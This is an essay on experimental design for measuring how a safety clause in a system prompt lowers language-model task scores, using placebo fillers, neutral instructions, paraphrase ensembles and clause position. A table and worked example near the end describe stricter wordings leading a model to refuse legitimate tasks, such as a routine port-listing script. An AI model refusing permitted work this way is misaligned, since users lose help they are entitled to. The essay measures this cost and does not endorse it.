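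Generating placebos automatically doesn't entirely remove the researcher's influence, because someone still has to choose the prompts. In *Improving Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Crabtree and Marx generated more than a million GPT-2 texts from 4,335 opening phrases and measured how positive or negative each text was. The tone varied greatly with the social group, political affiliation or place mentioned in the opening phrase. The average tone of thousands of placebos can therefore be skewed if the set of opening phrases is, and Shaw and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter for language models too.

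For a safety clause, the experimenter first defines the population of filler texts in writing. It might consist of three-sentence descriptions of ordinary workplaces, on subjects that don't occur in the benchmark. Each description has the same token count as the clause and a tone rating within a fixed range. A language model writes a few hundred, and raters screen them for leftover safety meaning. Before any scored run, the experimenter randomly draws perhaps 20 of those that pass. Neutral instructions need a separate population.

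In a survey, each person normally reads one placebo. A language model can attempt the same task with every filler and carries nothing over between attempts, so an experimenter with enough compute can run all the tasks with all the fillers and score each filler separately. Assigning a random filler to each task takes much less compute and estimates the same average, but with 500 tasks and 20 fillers, each filler is used on only about 25 tasks, which is too few to tell which fillers are unusual.

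The score with filler j can be written as

P<sub>j</sub> = μ + a<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>j</sub>,

where μ is the average over the whole population, a<sub>j</sub> is the filler's own effect, with standard deviation τ, and e<sub>j</sub> is run-to-run noise, with standard deviation σ. More repeated runs reduce σ but do nothing about τ. If τ is 2 points, an experiment with one filler has a standard error of at least 2 points in P, however many times the experimenter repeats it. A residual difference of 3 points would then be hard to distinguish from an unlucky choice of filler. With K fillers the variance of the average is (τ² + σ²)/K, so 16 fillers would bring the part due to τ down to half a point.

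The report should give the spread across fillers as well as the average. Scores vary between runs even with the same filler, so the observed variance across fillers is roughly τ² + σ², where τ is the standard deviation of the fillers' true effects and σ is the standard deviation of the run-to-run noise. The experimenter can estimate σ by running one filler several times, then subtract σ² from the observed variance to get τ². If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across fillers and 1.0 across identical runs, τ is about √(2.25 − 1.00), or 1.1 points.

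### Does the average mean anything?

One could object that an average over odd fillers doesn't correspond to any clear question, because no developer is choosing between a safety clause and an unrelated paragraph about a bakery. The average also depends on an arbitrary collection of texts, so a different collection would give a different P, and it may hide that some fillers raise the score while others lower it.

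This is partly right. A developer who only wants to know how much a prompt's score will fall when the clause is added needs N − S and no placebo. If the choice is between the safety clause and some other specific text, the experimenter should test that text. Averaging over placebos is for working out why the score fell, which requires estimating what the score would have been with text of the same size and form, but no safety content, in the same place. Many texts fit that description. Using only one doesn't avoid an arbitrary choice, and it gives no way to see how much the score varies from one filler to another.

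The objection matters more when τ, the variation in scores between fillers, is large. If a model's scores with 20 varied fillers all fall within a point of each other, the choice of fillers hardly matters. If the scores range over 8 points, "the effect of adding irrelevant text" has no single value for that model and benchmark, and reports should give the range along with the average.

The safety clause can also be ranked against individual fillers, without relying on their average. If it behaved like any other text from the population, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest when tested alongside 19 random fillers. A clause that scores below all 19 is therefore probably different in some way that matters, although that could be because it gives an order and the fillers don't.

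Using both descriptions and neutral instructions as controls helps with that last possibility. Suppose the safety clause scores 4 points below the average description but only 1 point below the average neutral instruction. The two residuals differ, as the objection implies, but the difference shows that neutral instructions lower the score by 3 points more than descriptions of the same length. Most of the 4 points therefore probably comes from giving the model something extra to do.

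## Does any added instruction lower task scores, whatever it says?

In the last example, the neutral instruction lowered the score by 3 points more than a description did, but those figures were invented. If real models score lower whenever they have one more instruction to follow, a control made of filler text won't detect it, and the drop will look like an effect of the safety content. How much this matters depends on how far scores drop when the added instruction shouldn't make the task harder. The evidence on that is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

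### Constraints taken from the model's own answers

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took instructions from a model's own correct answers, so that the model could follow them without doing anything differently. The model first solves a task with no extra instructions. If the answer is right, scripts and a second language model pick out features of its method, length, style, keywords and structure, and turn each into a constraint. For example, a correct answer with 20 sentences and no mention of metal might yield "write at least 18 sentences" and "don't use the word 'metal'". The model then gets the same task with five of these constraints, one of each type, added at the end. The researchers checked 200 constraints by hand, and 195 matched the answer they came from.

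Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of previously solved tasks that the model solves again:

SustainScore = E[ J<sub>x</sub>(M(x ⊕ C)) ], averaged over tasks x that M solved without constraints.

M(x ⊕ C) is the model's answer to task x with the constraints C attached. J<sub>x</sub> is 1 if that answer solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not it obeys the constraints. A model scores 100% if the constraints never disturb it.

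Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 questions that require combining several facts, and just over 300 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, 91.4%. It kept 96.7% of its solved mathematics problems, 85.0% of the questions and 92.6% of the programs. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest average, 64.1%. Some results for programming alone were much lower, with GPT-4.1 mini keeping 50.8% of its solved programs and GLM-Z1-32B 38.2%.

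The paper prints two of the failures. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up three people's crabs while writing at least 18 sentences, following a stated approach and avoiding the word "metal". It worked out all three numbers correctly, then wrote that 40 + 36 + 46 is 86. None of the constraints made the sum harder, so the error could be a real case of an instruction interfering with the task, or a slip that any change to the prompt might have caused.

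In the other failure, a constraint required Gemini 2.5 Flash to include the keyword "close" in its function or variable names. The model added it to the function name that the task had specified, so the answer failed although the logic was right. The constraint changed what the model had to deliver, or at least encouraged the model to change it. A neutral instruction that did this would lower P for reasons unrelated to the general burden of following instructions.

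The study tests neither a safety clause nor an instruction unrelated to the answer. All five constraints concern how to solve the task or write it up, unlike an instruction to check for harpsichords. The results can therefore suggest that harmless-looking instructions lower scores, but they can't show how much a neutral instruction would lower them.

### Half of the loss appears without any constraint

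Qi and colleagues tested whether the extra length caused the loss. They had a language model expand each mathematics problem to about the same number of words as the version with constraints, without adding information. The table shows, for each of six models, how many of its previously solved problems it solved again. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the part of the total loss that already occurred with the longer paraphrase.

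| Model | Longer paraphrase, % | Five constraints, % | Share of loss already present, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 58 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 | 70 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 52 |
| Average | 94.6 | 89.4 | 51 |

Scores fall by an average of 5.4 points with the paraphrase and 10.6 with the constraints, so about half of the loss appears even when the model has no constraint to follow. Qi and colleagues nevertheless call the drop with the paraphrase negligible and attribute the degradation to the constraints. In the terms used so far, with the constraints standing in for the safety clause, N is 100% by construction, N − P is 5.4 points and P − S is 5.2 points. The 5.2 points are still evidence of a real effect, since all six models did worse with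 the constraints than with the paraphrase, by 2.9 to 8.0 points.

The researchers kept only tasks that the model had already solved, so the starting score was 100% and could not rise. This selection effect produces a loss even when the new prompt does no harm, so the 5.4-point drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 tasks, and solves each of the other 20 half of the time. On a first run it solves about 90. If the experimenter reruns only those 90, the model again solves the 80 reliable ones but only about 5 of the 10 it was lucky with, which makes 85 out of 90, or 94.4%. The model hasn't changed, and on all 100 tasks it would still score about 90, because it would also solve about 5 of the 10 it missed the first time. In general, if p<sub>i</sub> is the chance of solving task i, the expected score on the selected tasks is

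Σp<sub>i</sub>² / Σp<sub>i</sub>,

which is below 100% unless the model solves every task either always or never.

Qi and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, but the selection effect still occurs because changing a few words can change the model's output. In their experiment, p<sub>i</sub> is better understood as the share of harmless rewordings with which the model solves task i. The made-up example gives almost exactly the paraphrase's 94.6%, so selection alone could explain that whole loss. Some of the loss may also come from the length or from flaws in the automatic paraphrases, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

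Selection should distort the results most where many tasks are on the edge of a model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 84.8% of the mathematics problems and kept 96.7% of those, but it solved 45.1% of the multi-fact questions and kept 85.0% of those. The paper reports no paraphrase control for the questions or the programs, so nobody knows how much of the larger losses on those tasks would remain after subtracting the loss from paraphrasing alone.

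The number of constraints offers another clue. Qi and colleagues also tested each type of constraint on its own, on the 15 smaller models. Averaging their figures over the five types gives this comparison:

| Tasks | One constraint, % solved again | Five constraints, % solved again |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89.4 | 87.0 |
| Multi-fact questions | 74.0 | 68.4 |
| Programming | 80.2 | 63.9 |

In mathematics, one constraint lowers the score by 10.6 points, and four more lower it by only another 2.4. If each instruction had its own separate effect, the loss from five should be several times the loss from one. Similarly, when the researchers required between 1 and 16 keywords in mathematics answers, the score fell sharply at first and levelled off after about five. A selection effect would produce this pattern, since the first change to the prompt exposes most of the lucky successes. So would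 a real but fixed loss from having any constraint at all. In programming, by contrast, the loss nearly doubles with five constraints, but each extra constraint on a program is also another chance to break what the tests expect.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) shows how large the selection effect can be. In tests of six open-weight models, 24.1% of the answers that had been right in free text became wrong when the prompt requested a format such as JSON or LaTeX. The average net fall in accuracy was only about 4 points, because many wrong answers became right, and SustainScore would not have counted those gains.

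*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, has the opposite selection because the researchers reran only failed attempts, whose results could only improve. Plain retries succeeded 20.9% of the time for a group of publicly released models and 13.1% of the time for a group of control models. When the researchers added a sentence telling the robot to follow the task instruction as written and make sure to succeed, the rates were 19.7% and 6.3%. Without the plain retries for comparison, the added sentence would seem to have helped both groups. Compared with plain retries, it made little difference for the publicly released models and roughly halved the success rate for the control models. This is some evidence that an instruction with no new content can do harm, though a robot controller is very different from a chat model with a system prompt.

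When an experiment uses only tasks the model has already solved, a plain retry is the right control for that selection if answers vary between runs. At temperature 0, a retry would mostly reproduce the old answers, so the experimenter needs a harmless rewording of the prompt instead. It's simpler to avoid selection by running every task in every arm. This isn't possible when the constraints are taken from successful answers, because failed tasks have none, but a placebo clause written in advance works for any task.

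### Do failing models pay too much attention to constraints?

Qi and colleagues suggest that constraints do harm by drawing too much of the model's attention, and they define a Constraint Attention Score to test this. At each step of the model's answer, they take an attention head, one of the units that make up the attention mechanism, and find the smallest set of tokens that receives half of its attention. They divide the constraints' share of that set by their share of all tokens in the context, so a score of 2 means that constraint tokens are twice as common in the set as in the context. Then they average the scores over the heads in the last four layers.

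On mathematics problems, in seven models, failed answers had higher constraint-attention scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. This fits the idea that constraints distract the model, but it is a correlation within the same runs. A model that is already failing a problem may attend more to the constraints because it can still satisfy them. Harder constraints could also both attract attention and cause errors. Answer length may matter too, because the score is divided by the constraints' share of the context. The same fraction of high-attention tokens therefore gives a higher score in a longer answer, which could explain some of the gap if failed answers tend to be longer.

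Testing whether attention causes the failures requires changing it and seeing whether the answers change too. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports such a test for instructions not to use a particular word. The researchers replaced some of a model's internal activations with those from a baseline without the instruction. In cases where the model had obeyed, replacing activations in the later layers raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38, while changes to early layers had no effect. A comparable test for SustainScore would weaken the attention to constraints in failed runs and count how many answers became correct. It would also need to weaken attention to some other part of the prompt, since any disturbance might turn a few failures into successes.

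### Repeated, trivial and formatting instructions

Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, found almost no effect on accuracy. Seven models answered 300 medical multiple-choice questions with zero to three copies of an instruction to work through eight headings in order and not to choose an answer before the third heading. The models got 3,793 of 6,300 answers right (60.21%) with one copy and the same number right with two. The second copy made them follow the eight-part procedure more completely, but they also committed to an answer too early slightly more often.

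Although the totals were equal, 170 of the 2,100 combinations of model and question had more correct answers with two copies, and 171 had fewer. If Lavrenko had kept only the combinations that were right every time with one copy, he could have found only losses. With this many changes, the difference has a margin of error of at least 0.6 points either way, so the result rules out a loss of several points but doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

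The effect of the first copy is more relevant to a placebo clause, because a second copy adds text and emphasis without asking for anything new. Accuracy was 60.90% with no instruction and 0.7 points lower with one copy, a small loss for a demanding eight-part procedure. Lavrenko found no significant effect of the instruction on accuracy in any position. But the procedure was meant to encourage careful diagnosis, and any benefit from that could have hidden a loss in accuracy from adding an instruction. The analysis was exploratory, and all the questions were medical.

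Formatting instructions seem to lower scores more, at least for some models. Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of the software that forces a model to comply with it, and found that the request alone caused most of the drop. But three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) averaged between 1.2 and 2.5 points higher with the request than without it.

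Some of the apparent drop in scores can come from how answers are marked. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models benchmark questions with a formatting rule, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, changed by less than a point, but they fell by 6 to 10 points on MMLU and by 3 to 11 on single GSM8K problems. The TriviaQA marker accepts a right answer anywhere in the response. The other two have to extract a letter (MMLU) or the last number (GSM8K), so an unusual format can more easily make them miss a right answer, which may explain some of the difference. The paper's most striking figure, a fall from 93% to 27%, compares single GSM8K problems without a rule to chains of three problems with a rule, so most of the fall could come from the longer chains.

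The closest thing to a neutral instruction in these studies is a ban on semicolons. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, added it to requests for explanations and advice, which a model can easily answer without semicolons. The ban made answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 13% to 34% less comprehensive, as rated by a language model that compared the answers side by side. The same models before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, showed smaller and less consistent effects across the paper's bans. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that tuned models rely on a few templates for a good answer, and that a ban can disrupt them.

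This is decent evidence that a trivial instruction can change what a model does. The study measured thoroughness, so its losses of 13% to 34% don't imply an equal drop in correct answers. The size of the loss also depends on how the judge rates answers. For one of the models, the average loss over all the bans was 23.4% when the judge saw both answers together and 3.5% when it rated each answer alone. Benchmarks that mark only a final answer might show no loss.

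Coding agents often receive whole files of project instructions, and even these don't clearly lower their success rate. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that such files made four agents take more steps and cost more to run, with no significant change in how many tasks they solved. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable change in two agents' success, though the experiment could rule out only effects larger than 10 to 15 points. These files also contain useful information about the project, which could offset a loss from the added instructions.

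The effect of adding an instruction may also depend on how many the prompt already has. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini lists of word-replacement rules to apply to meaningless text, and estimated that it could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The experiment measured how well the model followed the rules, not how well it did another task at the same time. Still, a clause that has no effect in a three-line prompt could plausibly lower scores in a crowded one, so it's safer to test placebos in the full system prompt the developer uses.

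### Choosing between filler and a neutral instruction

Some instructions lower some models' scores, and nobody can predict which. The placebo for a safety clause that gives an order should therefore be a neutral instruction of the same kind. If the clause is a plain prohibition, such as "Never give instructions for making weapons", the placebo can be a prohibition irrelevant to the benchmark, such as "Never give instructions for tuning harpsichords".

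A clause with three separate rules needs a placebo with three, because the programming results above suggest that the number of rules can affect the score. None of the placebo's rules should affect the form of the answer, or the placebo may lower the score, as the keyword "close" did.

Checking that an added instruction leaves the task unchanged takes more work than one might expect. *SciMIF* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added constraints to science questions and used automatic checks to confirm that the right answers stayed the same, but human reviewers still revised 884 of the 2,527 questions. A single neutral instruction for a whole benchmark takes much less work than thousands of tailored constraints, but the experimenter should still read it against a good sample of the tasks. They should also look at some failed answers to see whether the model got the problem wrong or gave the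 right answer in a form the marker missed.

Filler is enough when the safety clause itself asks for nothing, as in "This assistant works in a hospital, where mistakes can harm patients," or when the experimenter only wants to know whether the longer prompt explains the drop in score. An extra arm is also unlikely to change much if the scores with the safety clause and with filler differ by less than a point, with a narrow margin of error. The exception is a clause whose safety content might improve the answers, for example by making the model more careful, and so hide a drop that the instruction causes.

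An experimenter who can run only one placebo for a clause that contains instructions should choose the neutral instruction, because it can match both the clause's length and its demands on the model.

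## Why test several wordings of the same safety clause?

Even with a well-matched placebo, an experiment with one safety clause tests only one wording. Suppose a model scores 3 points lower with "Before you take any action, check whether the request could cause harm" than with the matching placebo about harpsichords. That is evidence about this wording on that model and benchmark, but developers usually want to know the effect of the rule itself, which they could have written in hundreds of other ways and may well reword later. Perhaps "before you take any action" makes an agent pause at every step, and the loss would disappear with a shorter instruction to do the same check.

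### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists had the same problem when they tested people on a few dozen words or sentences and drew conclusions about language in general. Clark (1973) named this mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. As Schuurman (2011) summarises the argument, the sentences in an experiment are a sample of those the researcher could have used, just as the participants are a sample of people. A test that treats the sentences as a fixed effect assumes that no other sentences are of interest, so it ignores the chance that others would have given a different result.

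*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) used simulations to estimate how often significance tests detect an effect that doesn't exist. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the people or only the language materials as a sample did so at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time for a test with an intended error rate of 5%.

In a prompt experiment, the benchmark tasks take the place of participants. Adding more tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty from using one wording, just as repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty from using one filler. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes this point about statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, which typically stays below 100% however many people take part. The paper gives the example of the "risky shift", the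 idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals. Almost all of that research used a single set of test materials, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

Using a single stimulus also makes it unclear what the experiment tested. If researchers compare reactions to one man and one woman, any difference could be due to the two people's age, height or manner rather than their sex. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) call this a threat to construct validity, meaning that the experiment may not have manipulated what the researchers think it did. Similarly, any effect of a single safety clause could be due to the rule itself, the word "illegal" or the stern opening. Wells and Windschitl also found that students and psychology faculty tended to overlook the need for several stimuli unless the problem was fairly obvious.

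*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn and two colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that stimuli should represent a wider population. It argues that researchers should choose stimuli for internal validity, so that the experiment identifies the right cause, and shouldn't worry about whether the effect would be the same size with other stimuli. This is a reasonable challenge to paraphrase ensembles, because an average over paraphrases, like an average over fillers, depends on a somewhat arbitrary collection of texts.

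Using several wordings also improves internal validity. An experimenter can include some that avoid the word "harm", some that are short, and some that state the rule without a stern opening. If the score falls by about the same amount with all of them, the main cause can't be the word "harm", the clause's length, or the stern opening. The experimenter should report the result for each wording as well as the average, so readers can see whether one or two odd wordings produced most of the loss.

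Yarkoni, as quoted in *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, advises assuming by default that a result holds only in situations very similar to the one tested. The post argues that even this can be too generous, because the result may not hold in the tested situation either. Similarly, one run with one wording of a safety clause may not reliably measure even that wording's effect.

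### How much do results change with the wording?

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how much benchmark results depend on the wording of the task instruction. They ran 20 models on 39 tasks with about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. On one task, a model ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Differences between paraphrases were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks whose paraphrases were written automatically.

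The most extreme results probably overstate how much wording matters. Mizrahi and colleagues scored each instruction on only 100 examples, and 240 paraphrases of a task make nearly 29,000 possible pairs. The pair with the largest difference in model rankings would look striking even if much of that difference were chance. The models were also small or old by current standards.

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence about a single prompt in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. They had a version of GPT-4 judge whether documents were relevant to a search, and rewrote the instructions in 42 ways. They measured its agreement with human assessors on 3,000 documents using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 depending on the wording, with an overall 95%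 interval of 0.50 to 0.71. The original wording scored 0.64.

These differences aren't just noise from the choice of documents. Thomas and colleagues split the documents randomly in half 1,000 times, each time picking the wording that did best on one half. In 989 of the splits, that wording also beat the original on the other half. But they saw nothing in the wordings that would have let them predict which would do well.

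*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports similar sensitivity to wording in newer models that rate text. Five models, including Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-oss-120B, rated the same material with an original prompt and four paraphrases, at a temperature close to 0. Agreement (kappa) was 0.89 when an identical prompt was repeated five times, but averaged 0.40 across models and types of rating with the five wordings. The paper also gives an overall figure of 0.24, but its detailed results average 0.40. Ten human annotators using the same paraphrased instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

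Random variation between runs can easily be mistaken for an effect of wording. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, agreement between the answers (kappa) was 0.39, about the same as with different wordings at a temperature near 0. An experimenter who tries each wording once at an ordinary temperature can't tell whether the answers changed because of the wording or by chance.

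Individual answers can also change a lot while the average barely changes. On three datasets with human ratings, the best wording's correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. A safety clause's effect on task performance is averaged over many tasks, so it may be much more stable than you would expect from the low kappa. None of these experiments varied a safety clause. They show only that rewording an instruction can change what models do, even when the wordings look equivalent.

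### Is this sensitivity an artefact of marking?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options instead of grading a full answer. Gemma-2-9B's scores under this method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when a second language model graded Gemma's answers against the correct ones.

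Fair marking doesn't always require a language model. On mathematics problems, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as those from a language model judge. The choice of judge model also made little difference on ARC-Challenge, where GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced nearly the same results.

This is a serious objection to some of the older evidence. Mizrahi and colleagues marked BIG-bench answers correct only if they matched the expected text exactly, so a change in answer format could lower the score, as it may have done in Mittal's tests. But in the main comparison of prompt designs by Thomas and colleagues, software failed to read only 90 of 96,000 outputs, so formatting errors are unlikely to explain why kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72.

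The results from Hua and colleagues also still show some sensitivity. Human annotators marked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. The average scores were stable because most of the changes cancelled out.

Even the stable averages vary enough to matter when measuring a small drop in task performance. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the standard deviations on ARC-Challenge were between about 0.4 and 1 point. If a safety clause lowered the score by 2 points on average, but the drop varied by 1 point between wordings, an experiment with one wording could easily measure a drop of 1 or 3 points. The drop might vary less than this, because comparing each wording with a placebo removes some of the variation, or more, because small changes in wording may affect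 when the model refuses.

It makes sense to fix the marking before testing paraphrases, since an ensemble can't correct a bad marker. Suppose every version of a safety clause leads the model to begin with "I have checked this request and it is safe", and the marker scores only the first line. All the wordings will then appear to lower the score, and their close agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is. If a language model does the marking, its prompt should stay the same in every arm, because Subasic and colleagues' results suggest that rewording it could change the marks too.

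### Writing and checking the paraphrases

The experimenter first writes down the rule in enough detail to settle borderline cases. For the 40-word safety clause used earlier, the rule covers harm and illegality, applies whenever either is possible, and requires the model to refuse with a brief explanation. It makes no exceptions, and the model must check the request before starting the task. A paraphrase may change the vocabulary, sentence order and tone, but must keep all these points.

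A language model can then generate candidates. Mizrahi and colleagues tried three methods: asking GPT-3.5 to rephrase an existing instruction, having it describe the task and then write new instructions from that description, and splitting the second method into separate steps. Writing from a description seems especially useful for a safety clause because it relies less on the original sentence. At least some wordings should be new, since the model under test may have been trained on published ones. Mizrahi and colleagues cite evidence that models perform better with instructions from their training data than with paraphrases of them.

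Human annotators judged 90% of the automatic paraphrases valid on one set of tasks and 84% on another. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that manual checking isn't necessary for comparing models. It is necessary here, though, because at those rates two or three of 20 safety clauses would be faulty, and because the annotators were checking for coherence and relevance to the task, which is a looser standard than stating exactly the same rule.

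A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two wordings will produce the same results. Subasic and colleagues compared numerical representations of their prompts' meanings and found an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, but pairs with higher similarity didn't produce more consistent ratings. Human annotators also scored how closely the prompts in each pair asked for the same evaluation, and the average was 76 out of 100. In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and the paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy but intelligible response would meet the first standard but might not meet the second.

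A better way to check that the wordings mean the same thing is to have people apply them. The experimenter writes perhaps 20 requests, most of them near the boundary of the rule, and gives each rater one wording at a time. For each request, the rater says whether the wording requires the model to help, refuse or do something else. Wordings that lead to the same decisions belong in the same ensemble. If raters disagree about a request under the original wording, the rule is vague about that request, and the experimenter should clarify it before blaming a paraphrase.

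The set also needs variety. If the check is so strict that only near-copies pass, the results will agree closely, but the experimenter will learn little about other ways of writing the rule. Subasic and colleagues measured vocabulary overlap as well as similarity in meaning, and the experimenter can likewise discard candidates that repeat most of another clause's words.

### "Avoid", "never" and "refuse if unsure"

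Drift is a change in meaning during paraphrasing. The three clauses below look like versions of one another and might well get high similarity scores. The table shows how a careful reader could apply each one to legitimate requests.

| Clause | "Add up this column" | "Write a script that lists the open ports on our server" | "Fix this function", with no stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid helping with requests that could cause harm. | Help | Probably help, because the request is routine | Help |
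| Never help with requests that could cause harm. | Help | Refuse, on a literal reading of "could" | Help, unless the function has an obvious harmful use |
| If you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse. | Help | Refuse, unless it is clear that the user may scan the server | Refuse, unless the purpose becomes clear |

"Avoid" leaves the model some room to weigh the benefits of helping against the risk. "Never" rules out that weighing, but it still applies only when harm is possible. "Refuse if unsure" requires the model to establish that helping is safe, so a lack of information becomes a reason to refuse.

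Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are legitimate but look somewhat risky, and the model would solve all of them if it tried. It refuses one in ten of them when the safety clause uses "avoid", three in ten with "never" and six in ten with "refuse if unsure". If the clauses have no other effect, they lower the benchmark score by 1, 3 and 6 percentage points.

Suppose true paraphrases of any one of these rules differ in cost with a standard deviation of 1 point. An experimenter who doesn't notice the drift builds an ensemble of 12 wordings, four for each rule. The variance is about 4.2 between the three rules and 1.0 within each rule, for a total of about 5.2. The standard deviation across wordings is therefore about 2.3 points, when it should be 1.

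Treating "avoid", "never" and "refuse if unsure" as paraphrases of one rule would make the model look very sensitive to phrasing, although about four-fifths of the variance comes from asking it to do different things. The average cost of 3.3 points wouldn't be the cost of any of the three rules. It would also be more than twice as uncertain as an average over 12 true paraphrases, so a real cost would be harder to detect. Placebos can't remove this variation, because harmless clauses about harpsichords with the same three wordings wouldn't reproduce the difference in how readily the model refuses a port scan.

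Small grammatical changes to a prompt can also change a model's accuracy. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) tested prompts they describe as semantically equivalent, including sets that differed only in a modal verb. LLaMA-30B's average accuracy at classifying film reviews was 75.5% with "must" and 86.0% with "would". OPT-30B's was 82.3% with "may" and 66.0% with "might". But "Must you find this movie review positive?" doesn't mean the same as "Would you find this movie review positive?", so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the change in meaning.

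Both models lacked instruction tuning, and Leidinger and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers, as in the rigid method that Hua and colleagues criticise. For two instruction-tuned models, accuracy on the same reviews varied by less than a point across the modal verbs. The large differences in the untuned models are therefore a poor guide to current models. However, the choice between "must" and "may" matters more in a safety clause, where it can turn a requirement into an option.

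An experimenter who finds before the scored runs that some wordings state a different rule can remove them, or sort the wordings into a separate ensemble for each rule. Separate ensembles are useful when a developer hasn't decided how strict to be. The difference between the ensembles' average scores estimates how much a stricter rule lowers scores, and the spread within each ensemble estimates the effect of phrasing.

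### Fixing the set and pairing the placebos

The experimenter should settle the list of wordings before seeing any scores, because choosing among them afterwards causes the same bias as choosing among fillers. The experimenter should later exclude a wording only because of its meaning, and should still report results for the full set.

Choosing the best wording is reasonable when the aim is to improve a prompt. A developer who will use one exact sentence can try several, pick the lowest-cost one that gives enough protection, and measure it again on new tasks. The second measurement fairly estimates that sentence's cost, but it doesn't show what the rule costs in general or what would happen if someone edited the sentence.

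Each wording also needs its own placebo. The table gives a paraphrase of the 40-word safety clause and a matching neutral instruction. Both have sentences of 7, 18 and 9 words, but the experimenter would still need to compare their token counts.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased safety clause | Check every request before doing anything else. Refuse any that might lead to harm or help someone break the law, and give a short reason. Begin the task only once the check is complete. |
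| Its neutral instruction | Check every request before doing anything else. Quote the relevant part of any that mentions a harpsichord or names a harpsichord player, and carry on. Begin the task only once the check is complete. |

If a paraphrase puts the rule in a bulleted list, its placebo should be bulleted the same way. Otherwise, any loss caused by the list format will seem to come from the wording.

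In a similar debate in psychology, according to Schuurman, Raaijmakers replied to Clark's followers that carefully matching the language materials greatly reduces the bias in tests that ignore variation between items. Matching a safety clause with a placebo also helps, but it removes only the effects of features the two share. One wording of the safety rule may still cause more refusals than another, and the experimenter needs to test several clause-placebo pairs to find out.

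The spread across pairs will slightly overstate the variance due to the safety wording, because the placebos also differ in their effects. Testing a few safety wordings with two or three placebos each shows how much of the spread comes from the placebos.

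## Does it matter where the clause stands in the prompt?

The position of a safety clause or its placebo in the prompt can affect the score in two ways. First, the clause may have a stronger effect in some positions than in others, for example if a model follows the last instruction before the question more closely than one in the middle of a long list. Second, inserting the clause shifts the surrounding text, so a formatting rule that used to come right before the question may now be 45 tokens away from it.

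The diagram shows the same short prompt in three arms. The number after each part is the token at which it starts.

```
No clause        role (1) | format rule (101) | question (141)
Placebo clause   role (1) | format rule (101) | placebo (141)       | question (186)
Safety clause    role (1) | format rule (101) | safety clause (141) | question (186)
```

The simple contrast compares the first row with the last, where the question is farther from the formatting rule. In the two lower rows, everything except the clause starts at the same token, so the extra distance cancels out of P − S if it lowers both scores equally. But both clauses are in the same slot, so P − S can't show what the safety clause would do at the top of the prompt.

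Made-up scores for three slots show the difference. The score with no clause is 80%.

| Slot | Placebo, % | Safety clause, % | N − P | P − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the prompt | 79 | 77 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 79 | 76 | 1 | 3 |
| Just before the question | 76 | 69 | 4 | 7 |

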